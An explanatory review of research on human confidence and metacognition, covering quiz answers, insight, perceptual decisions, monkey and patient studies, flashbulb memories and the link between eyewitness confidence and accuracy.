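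People are more confident in the popular answer because they draw on much the same considerations. When most of these favour one answer, more people choose it, and their samples are more unanimous. The calculation does not depend on which answer is true. If 70% of the considerations had favoured Canberra, the numbers would be the same with the names swapped, and the confident majority would be right.

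Koriat tested the model on data from 41 people who had answered 105 two-choice questions, such as whether Judy Garland or Greta Garbo played Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. Many of the questions were deliberately deceptive. Confidence averaged 70.9% when people gave the majority answer and 64.6% when they gave the minority answer, and the gap reached about 20 points on questions that almost everyone answered the same way. The pattern remained after Koriat adjusted for each person's usual level of confidence, so it was not due to confident people tending to give popular answers.

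The gamma correlation between confidence and correctness averaged +.47 on questions that most people got right and −.24 on questions that most people got wrong. On the questions most people got wrong, the answers a person was less sure of tended to be correct more often.

Brewer and Sampaio found a similar reversal in memory for sentences. Some of their sentences invited a particular mistake. For example, someone who reads that an absent-minded professor "didn't have" his car keys may remember that he forgot them. On a seven-point scale, people's confidence in their judgements about these deceptive sentences averaged 5.8 when they were wrong and 5.0 when they were right. For ordinary sentences, people were more confident when they were right.

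The same thing happens within one person over time. Three students did Koriat's word-matching task 20 times, on successive days where possible. When a student's answer to an item varied, she was on average 2 to 6 percentage points more confident on the days when she gave her more usual answer. In the general-knowledge experiment, people who saw the questions again repeated 95% of the answers they had been more confident in and 74% of the rest. Their confidence was good evidence of how strongly they favoured an answer, even when the answer was wrong.

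Koriat uses this to explain part of overconfidence. On 36 of the general-knowledge questions, confidence was 12.4 points higher than accuracy, but only 6.8 points higher than the share of other people who gave the same answer. Confidence was 12.8 points lower than the chance that the person would repeat the answer. When people try to judge whether they are right, they seem to use cues to how consistently they would choose the same answer. The experiment included many deceptive questions, so its figure for overconfidence is probably higher than it would be for ordinary questions.

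The model also links agreement to speed. In one version, people stop sampling once three considerations in a row favour the same answer. They stop sooner when most considerations favour the same answer, so a quick answer usually rests on consistent considerations. As this version predicts, people gave majority answers faster than minority ones.

Nobody has observed the samples. Koriat infers them from how answers vary between people and from one occasion to the next. The sample size of seven is also an assumption. People who had to list their reasons before choosing gave only 3.17 on average, but Koriat argues that many considerations are hard to put into words. Other theories also predict more confidence on questions where more people agree, and Koriat acknowledges that they could be adapted to predict the gap between majority and minority answers to the same question. Koriat and colleagues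 found that gap in general knowledge, social attitudes, beliefs and comparisons of line length, which supports the model. Koriat (2024) still holds that confidence monitors the reliability of people's choices and only indirectly their accuracy.

### The feeling of rightness

Confidence also affects whether people look for a better answer. Mata, Ferreira and Sherman (2013) discuss a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball together cost 110 cents, and the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost 110 cents and the two together would cost 120.

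Anyone who checks the answer "10 cents" can find the mistake, but some people don't check. *INSTINCT VS REASON*, the abstract of a 2010 talk, proposes that an intuition has two parts, the answer and a judgement of how right it feels, and that this feeling of rightness determines whether the person keeps thinking.

Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook (2011) tested the idea with the two-response procedure. Participants gave the first answer that came to mind and rated how right it felt, then took as long as they liked to reconsider before giving a final answer. When the first answer felt right, people spent less time rethinking it and were less likely to change it. Answers that came quickly felt more right.

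Researchers have found the same with Wason's selection task, in which people decide which cards to turn over to test a rule. Many people choose the cards that the rule mentions, which is often a mistake. They make these choices quickly, feel surer of them than of other choices, and reconsider them less. Feeling confident can therefore keep people from doing the thinking that might correct an error.

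Only some kinds of ease seem to affect how right an answer feels. In *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues*, Thompson, Prowse Turner and colleagues found that how quickly people produced an answer predicted their feeling of rightness, but how easily they could read the problem did not. In two experiments reported in *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023) varied how long it took participants to enter an answer they had already thought of. They found no evidence that this affected the feeling of rightness or the amount of rethinking.

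These studies leave open whether speed itself makes an answer feel right. Unlike Kelley and Lindsay, who made particular answers come faster, most of them only measured how fast people answered. Agreement among considerations could produce both the speed and the feeling, as it does in Koriat's model. The feeling also carries some information about mistakes, because people tend to feel less sure of their first answers when intuition and logic lead to different conclusions.

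### Sudden insight

Sometimes a solution arrives suddenly, with a feeling of pleasure and certainty. Psychologists call this an aha experience. Many people trust such moments, and there is evidence that they are often right to. *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions* (Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues, 2016) describes four experiments with puzzles. In one kind of puzzle, participants saw three words, such as "crab", "pine" and "sauce", and had to find a word that goes with all of them ("apple"). In another, they had to identify an object in a scrambled picture. They had 15 or 16 seconds for each puzzle and then said whether they had solved it by insight or step by step.

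Otto reports in *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right* that in the word puzzles, 94% of the solutions people attributed to insight were correct, compared with 78% of those they attributed to analysis. In the picture puzzles, the figures were 78% and 42%.

Part of the difference comes from guessing. In the word puzzles, 34% of the answers that people gave in the last five seconds were wrong, compared with 10% of earlier answers, and most of the late mistakes were analytic. *Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles* summarises Salvi and colleagues' explanation, that insights are all or nothing. When time runs out, someone working step by step has a partial solution to guess from, while someone waiting for an insight has none and gives no answer.

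Participants also labelled their own solutions after giving them. If people are more likely to call a solution an insight when they feel sure of it, the experiments partly show that confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, rather than that insight is a more accurate way of thinking.

The finding has held up in a much larger sample. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* reports on about 430 people who solved three kinds of puzzle in which one answer must fit several clues. Insight solutions were more often correct on all three, with effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) of 0.66 to 0.87. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. On the hardest puzzles, however, people were right only 38% of the time when they reported an insight, compared with 19% when they reported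 analysis. Answers that came with a feeling of insight were still more likely to be correct, but anyone who treated that feeling as near-certainty would have been far too confident.

### Insight about something else

If people use the aha feeling as a sign of truth, an aha about one thing might make another seem true. Bernstein (2002) found that unscrambling a word in a statement, as in "broke a dwniwo playing ball", made people more confident that the event had happened to them in childhood, and also raised their confidence about facts. *The role of revelation in the revelation effect in episodic recognition* (2026) suggests that people who have an aha while unscrambling a word may take the feeling as a sign that they remember the word.

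*The dark side of Eureka* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2020) reports a preregistered experiment with 300 people that tested the effect on belief. Participants rated factual claims as truer when they had solved an anagram in them, even if the claims were false. The effect was especially large when they reported an aha moment (*d* = 0.63).

A follow-up, *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2022), used claims that nobody can easily prove or disprove. Participants saw sentences such as "Free will is a powerful ____" with the anagram "oinliusl" below, and had 15 seconds to solve it. They then saw the full sentence, "Free will is a powerful illusion", and rated its truth from 1 to 12 before saying whether they had had an aha moment. The researchers recruited 1,500 people and then repeated the experiment with another 1,500.

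| | Average truth rating with an aha | Average truth rating without an aha | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 7.21 | 6.35 | 0.23 |
| Replication | 7.34 | 6.52 | 0.25 |
| Second experiment, no delay | 7.54 | 6.60 | 0.23 |
| Second experiment, 10-second delay | 6.20 | 6.02 | 0.03 |

The effects were well below the 0.63 of the 2020 experiment but consistent across samples. Simple fluency doesn't explain them well. An anagram makes a sentence harder to read, yet people rated sentences with anagrams higher than the same sentences without them. Among sentences whose anagrams people had solved correctly, ratings were still higher when the solution came with an aha.

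The evidence that the aha moment caused the higher ratings is weaker. The researchers could decide who saw anagrams but not who had an aha moment, and participants reported it only after rating the claim. A claim that seemed true might have made solving its anagram feel more like an insight. Laukkonen and colleagues answer that people had similar numbers of aha moments for the claims they believed most and least.

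The delay condition in the second experiment was meant to settle the matter, but it also changed how people saw the anagram. Without a delay, they solved it while looking at the unfinished claim. With a delay, they solved it by itself, using a hint, and saw the claim ten seconds later. The effect could have disappeared because the aha had faded or because people no longer connected the anagram with the claim. When the researchers looked only at correctly solved anagrams, the difference between the two conditions was no longer statistically significant.

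### False insights

An aha can also come with a wrong solution to the puzzle itself. Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced such false insights in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*. They had 150 students study lists of related words, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", and then solve anagrams. One anagram in each set looked like a word that fitted the list, such as "gardener", but was a scrambled version of an unrelated word, such as "endanger".

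The students had false insights on 37% of these trials, compared with 7% to 9% for other anagrams. The false insights felt almost as strong as the true ones, averaging 5.8 on a ten-point scale compared with 6.1 (*d* = 0.22). This difference was reliable, so the intensity of an insight was some evidence that it was true, but the difference was too small to help a person much in judging a single insight.

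The method resembles Kelley and Lindsay's in that earlier exposure makes a wrong answer easier to think of. Grimmer, Tangen and colleagues (2023) found in *The illusion of insight* that warning people about the trick in detail reduced false insights but did not eliminate them. False insights also do not seem limited to careless or delusion-prone people. Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) found in *Thinking style and psychosis proneness do not predict false insights* that neither trait predicted who would have them.

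People may also hold on to a false insight after seeing the correct solution. *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants compared their solutions with the correct ones and sometimes marked a wrong solution as right. Their aha ratings averaged 3.29 for the wrong solutions they marked as right and 2.44 for those they marked as wrong. Like the feeling of rightness, an aha seems to make people less willing to reconsider an answer.

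An aha is also a self-report about how the person reached the solution. Many psychologists have taken it as a sign of restructuring, in which someone abandons a mistaken view of a problem and suddenly sees it differently. Wiley and Miller (2026), in *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, argue that people infer the aha from cues, including how quickly the solution came and how pleased they are to have found it. They gave 377 students four puzzles that usually require restructuring, such as turning a triangle of coins upside down by moving three of them. For each one, the students reported the first move they considered, tried to solve the puzzle and then rated how much the solution felt like an aha moment.

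Students' aha ratings were highest when their first move was correct. If the aha came from restructuring, the ratings should have been highest when students started with a wrong move and later found the solution. In these puzzles, a strong aha was better evidence that a student had the right solution than that she had come to see the problem in a new way.

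## Whether confidence draws on a separate monitoring signal

Cues such as speed and agreement could affect confidence in two ways. A person might take her confidence from the same signal that produced her answer, so that a strong signal makes the answer both quick and confident. Or a further process might evaluate the answer, using some information that played no part in choosing it. Psychologists call these the first-order and second-order accounts. They mostly test the accounts with simple visual tasks, which let them control the evidence and collect hundreds of answers from each person.

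### One signal for choice and confidence

Suppose a woman watches a cloud of moving dots and has to say whether most of them are going left or right. Signal detection theory, a mathematical theory of decisions based on noisy evidence, represents her impression on each trial as a single number, which is negative if the impression favours left and positive if it favours right. The same display produces a different number each time because her eyes and brain add noise. Her decision boundary is zero, so she answers with whichever direction her impression favours.

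On the first-order account, her confidence depends on how far the number is from the boundary. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, express this confidence as the probability that her answer is correct. Suppose that rightward motion produces numbers averaging +1 and leftward motion produces numbers averaging −1, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the two directions are equally common, an impression of x should give her this much confidence:

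confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|x|))

An impression of 0.05 in either direction makes her about 52% confident, an impression of 1 makes her 88% confident, and an impression of 2 makes her 98% confident.

This account can explain why people are usually less confident in their mistakes when the evidence is strong. Strong rightward motion rarely produces an impression below zero, and when it does, the impression is usually only just below. But Fleming and Daw show that second-order accounts predict the same pattern, so it doesn't distinguish between the accounts.

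Errors that people notice are more informative. On the first-order account, confidence in a two-choice task can't fall below 50%, because people choose whichever answer their impression favours. They could feel that they were guessing, but not that they were probably wrong. Yet people in simple laboratory tasks often realise very quickly, without feedback, that they have pressed the wrong key. Scalp electrodes also pick up a characteristic brain response to errors, the error-related negativity, at around the time of the key press.

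### Noticing an error without new evidence

The first-order account can explain these errors if evidence keeps arriving after the choice. The woman may press "left" while her brain is still processing the last few dots, and those dots may then tip the total towards "right". This postdecisional account explains many changes of mind, but it requires new evidence. Fleming and Daw point out that people detect some errors so fast that the account may not fully explain them.

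In their second-order account, Fleming and Daw treat choice and confidence as depending on two signals that are correlated but not identical. They compare this to two people watching the same dots. One answers, and the other says how likely the answer is to be right. The second person can't see the first person's impression, so she relies on her own impression, the answer she heard, and some idea of how reliable each of them is and how often they are wrong together. Fleming and Daw propose that people judge their own answers in the same way.

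Suppose the signal behind the woman's choice is slightly negative, so she presses "left", but the signal behind her confidence is +1.5, which favours "right". If both signals are as noisy as before and the correlation between them is 0.5, her confidence in her answer is 21% in Fleming and Daw's model. She thinks she has probably made a mistake, although no evidence has arrived since she pressed the key, because the signal behind her confidence already favoured "right" but did not control her choice.

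The confidence signal must therefore contain information that the choice signal lacks. If the two signals were identical, the account would reduce to the first-order one. A noisy copy of the choice signal wouldn't be enough either, because it would contain no independent evidence about the dots.

The woman's answer also counts as evidence. Based on her confidence signal alone, "left" would have only a 5% chance of being correct. Pressing "left" raises this to 21%, because her choice is evidence about a signal she can't observe. If her confidence signal were exactly neutral, she would still be about 72% confident, because she knows that her answers are usually right.

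The model therefore predicts that people will judge their accuracy better if they answer before they rate their confidence. In an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, people judged whether a word was the solution to an anagram they had studied. Their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better when they rated it after deciding than before. Fleming and Daw had run their simulations before they learned of this result. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports a similar benefit in two later experiments. The model also predicts lower average confidence after an answer, but only one of the two experiments found this.

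Fleming and colleagues also tried interfering with information about the action itself. They applied a magnetic pulse to the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, while people made difficult visual judgements. Accuracy did not change, but confidence in correct answers fell when the pulse favoured a different movement from the one the person made, and rose when it favoured the same movement.

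These results suggest that confidence uses more than the evidence behind the choice, but they don't show that a separate system produces it. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, argue that confidence and error detection both depend on continued processing within the systems that made the original decision. Fleming and Daw's model describes what people compute, not where in the brain they compute it, and they don't claim that confidence is always second-order.

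### Separating self-monitoring from accuracy

Researchers comparing how well people monitor themselves have to allow for how well those people do the task. Signal detection theory measures task performance with d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average signals for the two possible displays, divided by the standard deviation. In the dots example, the averages are +1 and −1 and the standard deviation is 1, so d′ is 2, and someone who favours neither answer would be right 84% of the time.

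Maniscalco and Lau (2012) developed meta-d′, the d′ that a person would need to produce her confidence ratings if she based them on the choice signal without losing any information. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ measures how efficiently she monitors her own answers.

Suppose Cara and Dan each judge 1,000 displays and say whether they are sure of each answer. They are equally accurate, and each says "sure" 523 times.

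| | Cara | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 841 | 841 |
| Wrong answers | 159 | 159 |
| Sure when right | 500 (59%) | 472 (56%) |
| Sure when wrong | 23 (14%) | 51 (32%) |
| d′ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Meta-d′ | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Meta-d′ / d′ | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Cara's ratings are as informative as the signal behind her choices allows, so her ratio is 1. Dan is sure of more than twice as many wrong answers as Cara is. His ratings separate right from wrong answers only as well as those of an ideal first-order observer with a d′ of 1, who would get 69% of the answers right. Some of the information that Dan used to choose his answers did not reach his confidence ratings.

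On the simplest first-order account, everyone's ratio should be 1. A ratio above 1 would suggest that confidence uses information that the choice did not. Fleming and Daw say that such ratios are common in experiments. In their simulations, these ratios occur when the simulated person can detect errors. But Maniscalco and Lau had suggested that ratios above 1 could be artefacts, of estimation error for example.

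The ratio has other weaknesses. Rahnev (2025) tested it alongside 16 other measures in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*. Meta-d′ rose steeply when the task became easier. Dividing it by d′ to get the ratio removed most of this effect but overcorrected slightly, so people scored a little lower on easier tasks. The ratio also rose somewhat when Rahnev recoded the same ratings to make people look more confident.

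The ratio's instability is the most serious problem for comparing people like Cara and Dan. When Rahnev calculated it from 400 trials on different days, its reliability was only 0.42, where 1 means perfect agreement. People's average confidence was much more stable, with a reliability above 0.86. Dan's score on one day would therefore be weak evidence that he is generally poor at monitoring himself.

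A low score also isn't enough to identify its cause. In Fleming and Daw's model, meta-d′ can fall because the confidence signal has become noisier or because the two signals have become more alike. Other measures have weaknesses too, and Rahnev found none that was best for every purpose.

### Impairing confidence but not memory in monkeys

If a separate process produces confidence, damaging that process should impair confidence judgements without affecting the answers. Miyamoto, Osada and colleagues (2017) tested this with two macaques in *Causal neural network of metamemory for retrospection in primates*. On each trial, a monkey saw four pictures in turn. A few seconds later, it saw one picture beside a symbol meaning "not seen", and had to move a joystick towards the picture if that picture had been among the four, or towards the symbol if not.

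The monkey then bet on its answer. A high bet earned the most juice if the answer was right, but if it was wrong, the monkey got no juice and had to wait ten seconds. A low bet always earned a smaller amount. The monkeys made high bets more often after right answers, so their bets contained information about their accuracy. They did not seem to use their own speed as a cue, because their response times were similar before high and low bets.

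Brain scans showed two frontal sites that were more active when the monkeys went on to bet high. The site in area 9 was linked to memory for the first three pictures, and the site in area 6 to memory for the last. The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily suppresses brain activity, into one site at a time.

Suppressing area 9 made the monkeys' bets match their accuracy less well for the earlier pictures, and suppressing area 6 did the same for the last picture. The researchers detected no loss of recognition memory in either case, and injections of salt water had no effect on the bets. Suppressing either area impaired bets about one kind of memory much more than the other, so the monkeys can't simply have lost interest in betting or forgotten how it worked.

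Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019), in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, also found that monkeys' judgements about their memories depended on this upper part of the frontal lobe. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, did not have the same effect.

These experiments are good evidence that the brain needs an extra process to turn a memory into a confidence judgement, but weaker evidence that this process has its own information. Miyamoto and colleagues describe the two frontal sites as reading out confidence from the networks that store and retrieve memories. The same signal of memory strength might produce the answer directly and affect the bet only after passing through area 9. Suppressing area 9 would then impair the bet but not the answer.

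Monkeys may also be able to judge how well they are about to do. In Miyamoto, D'Ambrogio and colleagues (2026), *Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition*, four macaques chose between a visual task that guaranteed juice for a correct answer and an easy task that gave juice only some of the time. On equally difficult displays, they did better on the visual task when they had turned down good odds on the easy task than when they had turned down poor ones, so they seemed to know something about their chances on that particular trial. While they were choosing, activity in a frontal area called 45a rose with their likelihood of success. Activity related to the visual decision itself came from other areas.

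### Patients with brain damage

Brain damage can also impair people's judgements of their own performance while leaving the performance largely intact. In *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014) studied patients with damage near the front of the frontal lobes. These patients were worse at judging their accuracy on a visual task but could still judge it on a memory task. The study included only seven such patients.

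The review *The neural basis of metacognitive ability* suggests that predictions and later confidence judgements also depend partly on different brain areas. Damage to the lower middle part of the right frontal lobe made feelings of knowing less accurate but did not affect people's confidence in answers they had already given. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, had inaccurate feelings of knowing even when their recognition matched that of a comparison group. If these findings hold up, the brain has several monitoring processes, and someone could be good at judging what she sees but bad at predicting what she will remember.

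Damage from strokes, tumours or surgery is rarely confined to one area, and the brain may reorganise afterwards. Researchers have therefore also tried to disrupt monitoring briefly in healthy people.

### The dispute over brain stimulation

Rounis and colleagues (2010) used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head sends magnetic pulses that alter activity in the brain below. They stimulated the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper sides of the frontal lobes, in 20 people. Before and after stimulation, participants judged whether a square was to the left or right of a diamond and whether they had seen the shapes clearly. The experimenters adjusted the contrast to keep accuracy near 75%. After real stimulation, but not after sham stimulation, participants' clarity ratings corresponded less closely to whether their answers were right.

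Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017), in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*, failed to replicate this. They recruited 90 people and stimulated different areas in different groups. The control group received real stimulation at the top of the head instead of a sham, which made it harder for participants to guess what the experimenters expected. After exclusions, the key comparison, between 12 people in the prefrontal group and 12 in the control group, showed no impairment. In a second experiment, the researchers analysed 17 people and found none whose self-monitoring worsened after prefrontal stimulation but not after control stimulation.

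The dispute is mainly about the exclusions. Meta-d′ can change wildly when someone gives nearly all their right answers, or hardly any of their wrong ones, the same rating. Bor and colleagues excluded 27 of the 90 participants in their first experiment because of such extreme response rates. The same rule would have excluded 13 of the 20 people in the original study. When Bor and colleagues put the 27 people back in, they found a significant difference between the prefrontal and control groups, but it came more from an unexpected improvement in the control group than from a decline in the prefrontal group.

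Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters (2018) replied in *On a ‘failed’ attempt to manipulate visual metacognition with transcranial magnetic stimulation* by simulating 1,000 experiments like Bor's first. Exclusions barely changed the false positive rate, which was 4.6% without them and 4.8% with them. The experiments were also too small to detect a real effect reliably, finding it only 30% of the time without exclusions and 41% with them.

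Ruby and colleagues then asked how likely an effect is to be real if it disappears after exclusions. This disappearance occurred in 8.9% of the simulated experiments with a real effect and 2.9% of those without one. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the effect was real would be 8.9 / (8.9 + 2.9), or about 75%.

The replication team replied in *Response to Ruby et al* (Bor, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) that researchers should exclude data when a measure has stopped working, regardless of the effect on the false positive rate. They also reported that the result in their full sample was no longer significant when they estimated meta-d′ in two other ways. Finally, they objected to the assumption of even odds because another experiment had found that prefrontal stimulation improved self-monitoring.

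Neither side has strong evidence. The 75% figure depends on simulated participants modelled on the original study and corresponds to odds of about three to one in favour of an effect. But when Bor and colleagues combined the data from their two experiments, they found odds of about three to one against an effect.

Later experiments have not resolved the disagreement. Martin, Lane and Hsu (2023), in *DLPFC-PPC-cTBS effects on metacognitive awareness*, analysed data from 21 people and found no effect of prefrontal stimulation on the original task. The stimulation did impair self-monitoring when the square and diamond were illusory shapes, suggested only by notched circles at their corners. Martin and colleagues think the prefrontal cortex may matter more when people have to rely on expectations, but regard their results as inconclusive. *Perceptual metacognition of human faces* concludes from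 another stimulation experiment that the lateral prefrontal cortex helps people judge their perception of faces.

Overall, the case for a separate monitoring process rests more on the monkey experiments and the patients than on brain stimulation in healthy people.

### How a monitoring signal can mislead

If confidence draws on a separate signal, a person may have evidence about her own thinking that nobody else has. Someone who watched the same dots and heard her answer would still lack her confidence signal. This is a form of privileged access, but it doesn't require her to observe the choice signal directly. On Fleming and Daw's account, she infers how well she did, much as she would infer how well another person did.

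The inference can fail when both signals are wrong in the same way. Someone who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia may check her answer against the same facts that suggested it, and so find nothing wrong.

A person's confidence can also be inaccurate because she misjudges her own reliability. Fleming and Daw simulated people with equally noisy signals but different beliefs about how noisy those signals were. The beliefs alone made some of them overconfident and others underconfident.

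Low confidence also does not show that nothing is stored. After the injections, Miyamoto's monkeys recognised the pictures about as well as before, but their bets predicted less reliably whether their answers were right.

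## Confidence in memories of events

A memory of an event has more parts than a quiz answer or a judgement about moving dots. Someone who remembers a childhood birthday party may picture the cake clearly, feel as if she is back in the room, and believe that the party really happened. Psychologists measure these separately, as vividness, reliving and belief. In *Memories people no longer believe in can still affect them*, participants rated how clearly they could see the people and objects in a memory, and whether it was "as if I am living the occurrence again". One measure of belief was whether they would be confident enough in the memory to testify in court. Belief is the closest of the three to subjective confidence.

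### Memories that people no longer believe

The psychologist Jean Piaget remembered a man trying to kidnap him when he was a small child, and his nanny fighting the man off. According to *Unringing the bell*, he learned as an adult that the nanny had made the story up. He stopped believing the attempt had happened but could still picture it vividly.

Psychologists call this a non-believed memory. Many people report having one, according to *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*. The paper also mentions people who remembered severe childhood abuse and later found incontestable proof that the events could not have happened. In the more familiar reverse case, people believe that they celebrated their first birthday but don't remember it.

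Scoboria and colleagues proposed that people who remember an event normally also believe that it happened, and that people who believe it happened also find it plausible. Participants' ratings of ten possible childhood events supported this. Non-believed memories, in which people remember an event but do not believe it happened, are exceptions. They show that belief reflects more than how vivid a memory is.

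Belief and recollection also depend on different things. *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust* reports that sensory detail, reliving and emotional intensity are good predictors of how strongly people recollect an event, but not of how firmly they believe it happened. Plausibility predicts belief but not recollection. When other people contradict a memory, belief changes more easily than recollection. A person's confidence in a memory can therefore rise or fall, for good reasons or bad ones, while the memory stays much the same.

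### Remembering a word that was not on the list

People can also vividly recall an event that never took place and firmly believe that it did. Roediger and McDermott (1995) demonstrated this with lists of related words, building on earlier work by James Deese. After studying a list that includes "butter", "knife" and "slice", many people recall or recognise "bread", which was not on it.

*Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm* reports that four or five related words are enough to produce the illusion, that the false memories can last for weeks or months, and that warning people beforehand reduces the illusion without eliminating it. In some conditions, people are as likely to recognise the missing word as the words they studied. They often say that they recollect it vividly and are highly confident that it was on the list.

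*Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes* describes one explanation, in which each studied word partly activates "bread" in memory, and people later fail to notice that the activation didn't come from seeing "bread" itself. If so, their confidence reflects something in memory, but they are mistaken about its source. Like Koriat's deceptive questions, the lists are designed to produce a particular mistake, so they are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary life.

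### Flashbulb memories

Many people are sure they remember exactly how they heard about a shocking public event. Brown and Kulik named these flashbulb memories in 1977 and proposed a special memory mechanism to explain why they were so accurate. But Day and Ross (2014), in *Predicting confidence in flashbulb memories*, point out that both men wrote as if they were completely confident in their own flashbulb memories. This confidence probably contributed to their belief that such memories are unusually accurate.

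Researchers can rarely check these memories directly, because there is usually no record of how a particular person heard the news. Instead, they collect an account soon after the event and compare it with a later one. At least one account must be wrong if the two conflict, but both could be wrong even if they agree, so this method measures consistency rather than accuracy.

Neisser and Harsch (1992) used this method with students, questioning them soon after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 and again more than two years later. *The autobiographical IAT* cites the study as evidence that people's confidence does not fall even when it is clear that things did not happen as they remember.

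Talarico and Rubin (2003), in *Confidence, Not Consistency, Characterizes Flashbulb Memories*, compared flashbulb memories with ordinary ones. On 12 September 2001, 54 Duke University students recorded how they had first heard about the previous day's terrorist attacks and described a recent everyday event. Each student answered the questions again 1, 6 or 32 weeks later.

The students' accounts became less consistent over time, and the two kinds of memory did not differ in consistency. But vividness, the sense of recollection and belief in the memory's accuracy declined only for the everyday event. Students who had reacted to the news with stronger physical signs of emotion later believed more firmly in their memory of hearing it, but their accounts were not more consistent.

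As the students' everyday memories became less consistent, they trusted them less, as people with reasonable insight into their memory would. They seem to have missed the same decline in their memories of the attacks. Talarico and Rubin (2007), in *Flashbulb memories are special after all; in phenomenology, not accuracy*, found the same pattern over a year.

Hirst and colleagues (2015) followed people's memories of the September 11 attacks for ten years. According to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, people forgot a good deal in the first three years about how they had heard the news. Their memories then stabilised, and their confidence was still high after ten years. News coverage and conversation helped to correct people's mistakes about the attacks themselves. Presumably they did less to correct personal details, which the news didn't cover.

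A few studies have found good consistency in flashbulb memories even after long delays, but most have found substantial declines. A person's certainty about such a memory is reasonable evidence that the event affected her deeply, but much weaker evidence that she heard the news the way she describes.

### How accurate free recall can be

People's memories of events are often better than these findings suggest. In *The Truth Is Out There*, Diamond, Armson and Levine (2020) tested memories of real experiences that they had set up so that they could check every detail. One was a tour of an art gallery. There were 74 participants, according to Discover's *The Surprising Accuracy of Memory*, and they recalled the experiences in their own words days to years later.

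Between 93% and 95% of the details participants reported were correct. Older participants and those tested after longer delays remembered less, but what they remembered was just as accurate. Memory scientists and other academics surveyed had expected far lower accuracy. However, the Association for Psychological Science reports that even at best, participants recalled only about 25% of the experience.

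The researchers reported how accurate these memories were, not how confident people were in them. But confidence may have contributed to the result, because the participants chose what to mention, and people who can withhold answers tend to leave out the ones they doubt. The 95% may therefore reflect good judgement about which details to report as well as good memory.

Diamond notes in *How accurate is our memory?* that the conditions were favourable. Nobody gave the participants misleading information or asked them leading questions, and they had no very similar events to confuse with the ones they were recalling.

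### A witness's first identification

A witness at a police lineup has a narrower task than someone describing a gallery tour. She has to say whether one of several faces belongs to the person who committed the crime. A proper lineup has one suspect and usually five or more fillers, people the police know to be innocent.

Courts in the United States have become wary of witnesses' confidence. New Jersey judges, for example, instruct juries that confidence is generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy. Early research seemed to support this view, since the correlation between confidence and accuracy was usually between 0 and .20. But a 1995 meta-analysis found a correlation of .41 among witnesses who picked someone from a lineup.

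Juslin and colleagues (1996) showed that this correlation can be low even when confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose half the witnesses are 70% confident and 70% of them are right, while the other half are 80% confident and 80% of them are right. The correlation is only about .12, because the two groups are so similar. A low correlation means that confidence separates right from wrong witnesses poorly across the whole group, but a jury with one witness needs to know how often witnesses with her level of confidence are right.

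Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, reanalysed earlier eyewitness experiments. In most of these, participants watched a staged crime and then saw a lineup with or without the culprit. Across 15 experiments with comparable confidence scales, suspects identified with 90% to 100% confidence were the culprit 97.1% of the time, and suspects identified with 0% to 20% confidence were the culprit 63.7% of the time. Guessing would have produced 50%. High-confidence accuracy was at least 94% in every experiment.

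Those figures leave out witnesses who picked a filler, since the police already know that such a witness is wrong. Excluding these witnesses makes accuracy look much higher. In one of the experiments, by Brewer and Wells (2006), about 85% of highly confident choices were correct when the researchers counted mistaken picks of fillers. Suppose 100 confident witnesses each pick someone, 85 of them correctly and 15 from lineups without the culprit. In a fair lineup of six, about one in six of those 15 mistakes, or 2.5, would be picks of the innocent suspect. Accuracy among identified suspects would then be 85 / (85 + 2.5), or 97%, even though 15% of the confident witnesses had picked the wrong person.

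Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. For a court, the 97% is the chance that an identified suspect is guilty, and it is high partly because most mistaken identifications are of fillers, which it doesn't count. The 85% is closer to how much a witness should trust her own feeling of recognition. Averaged across the 15 experiments, witnesses' confidence was almost perfectly calibrated when scored in the second way.

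The result applies to witnesses who pick someone from the lineup. When witnesses say the culprit is not in the lineup, their confidence is much less informative.

### The conditions for high accuracy

Wixted and Wells limit their claim to a witness's first identification, before anything has contaminated her memory, and to what they call pristine procedures. In these, the lineup contains only one suspect, who does not stand out from the fillers. The officer does not know which person is the suspect, warns the witness that the culprit may not be in the lineup, and records her confidence immediately after she chooses.

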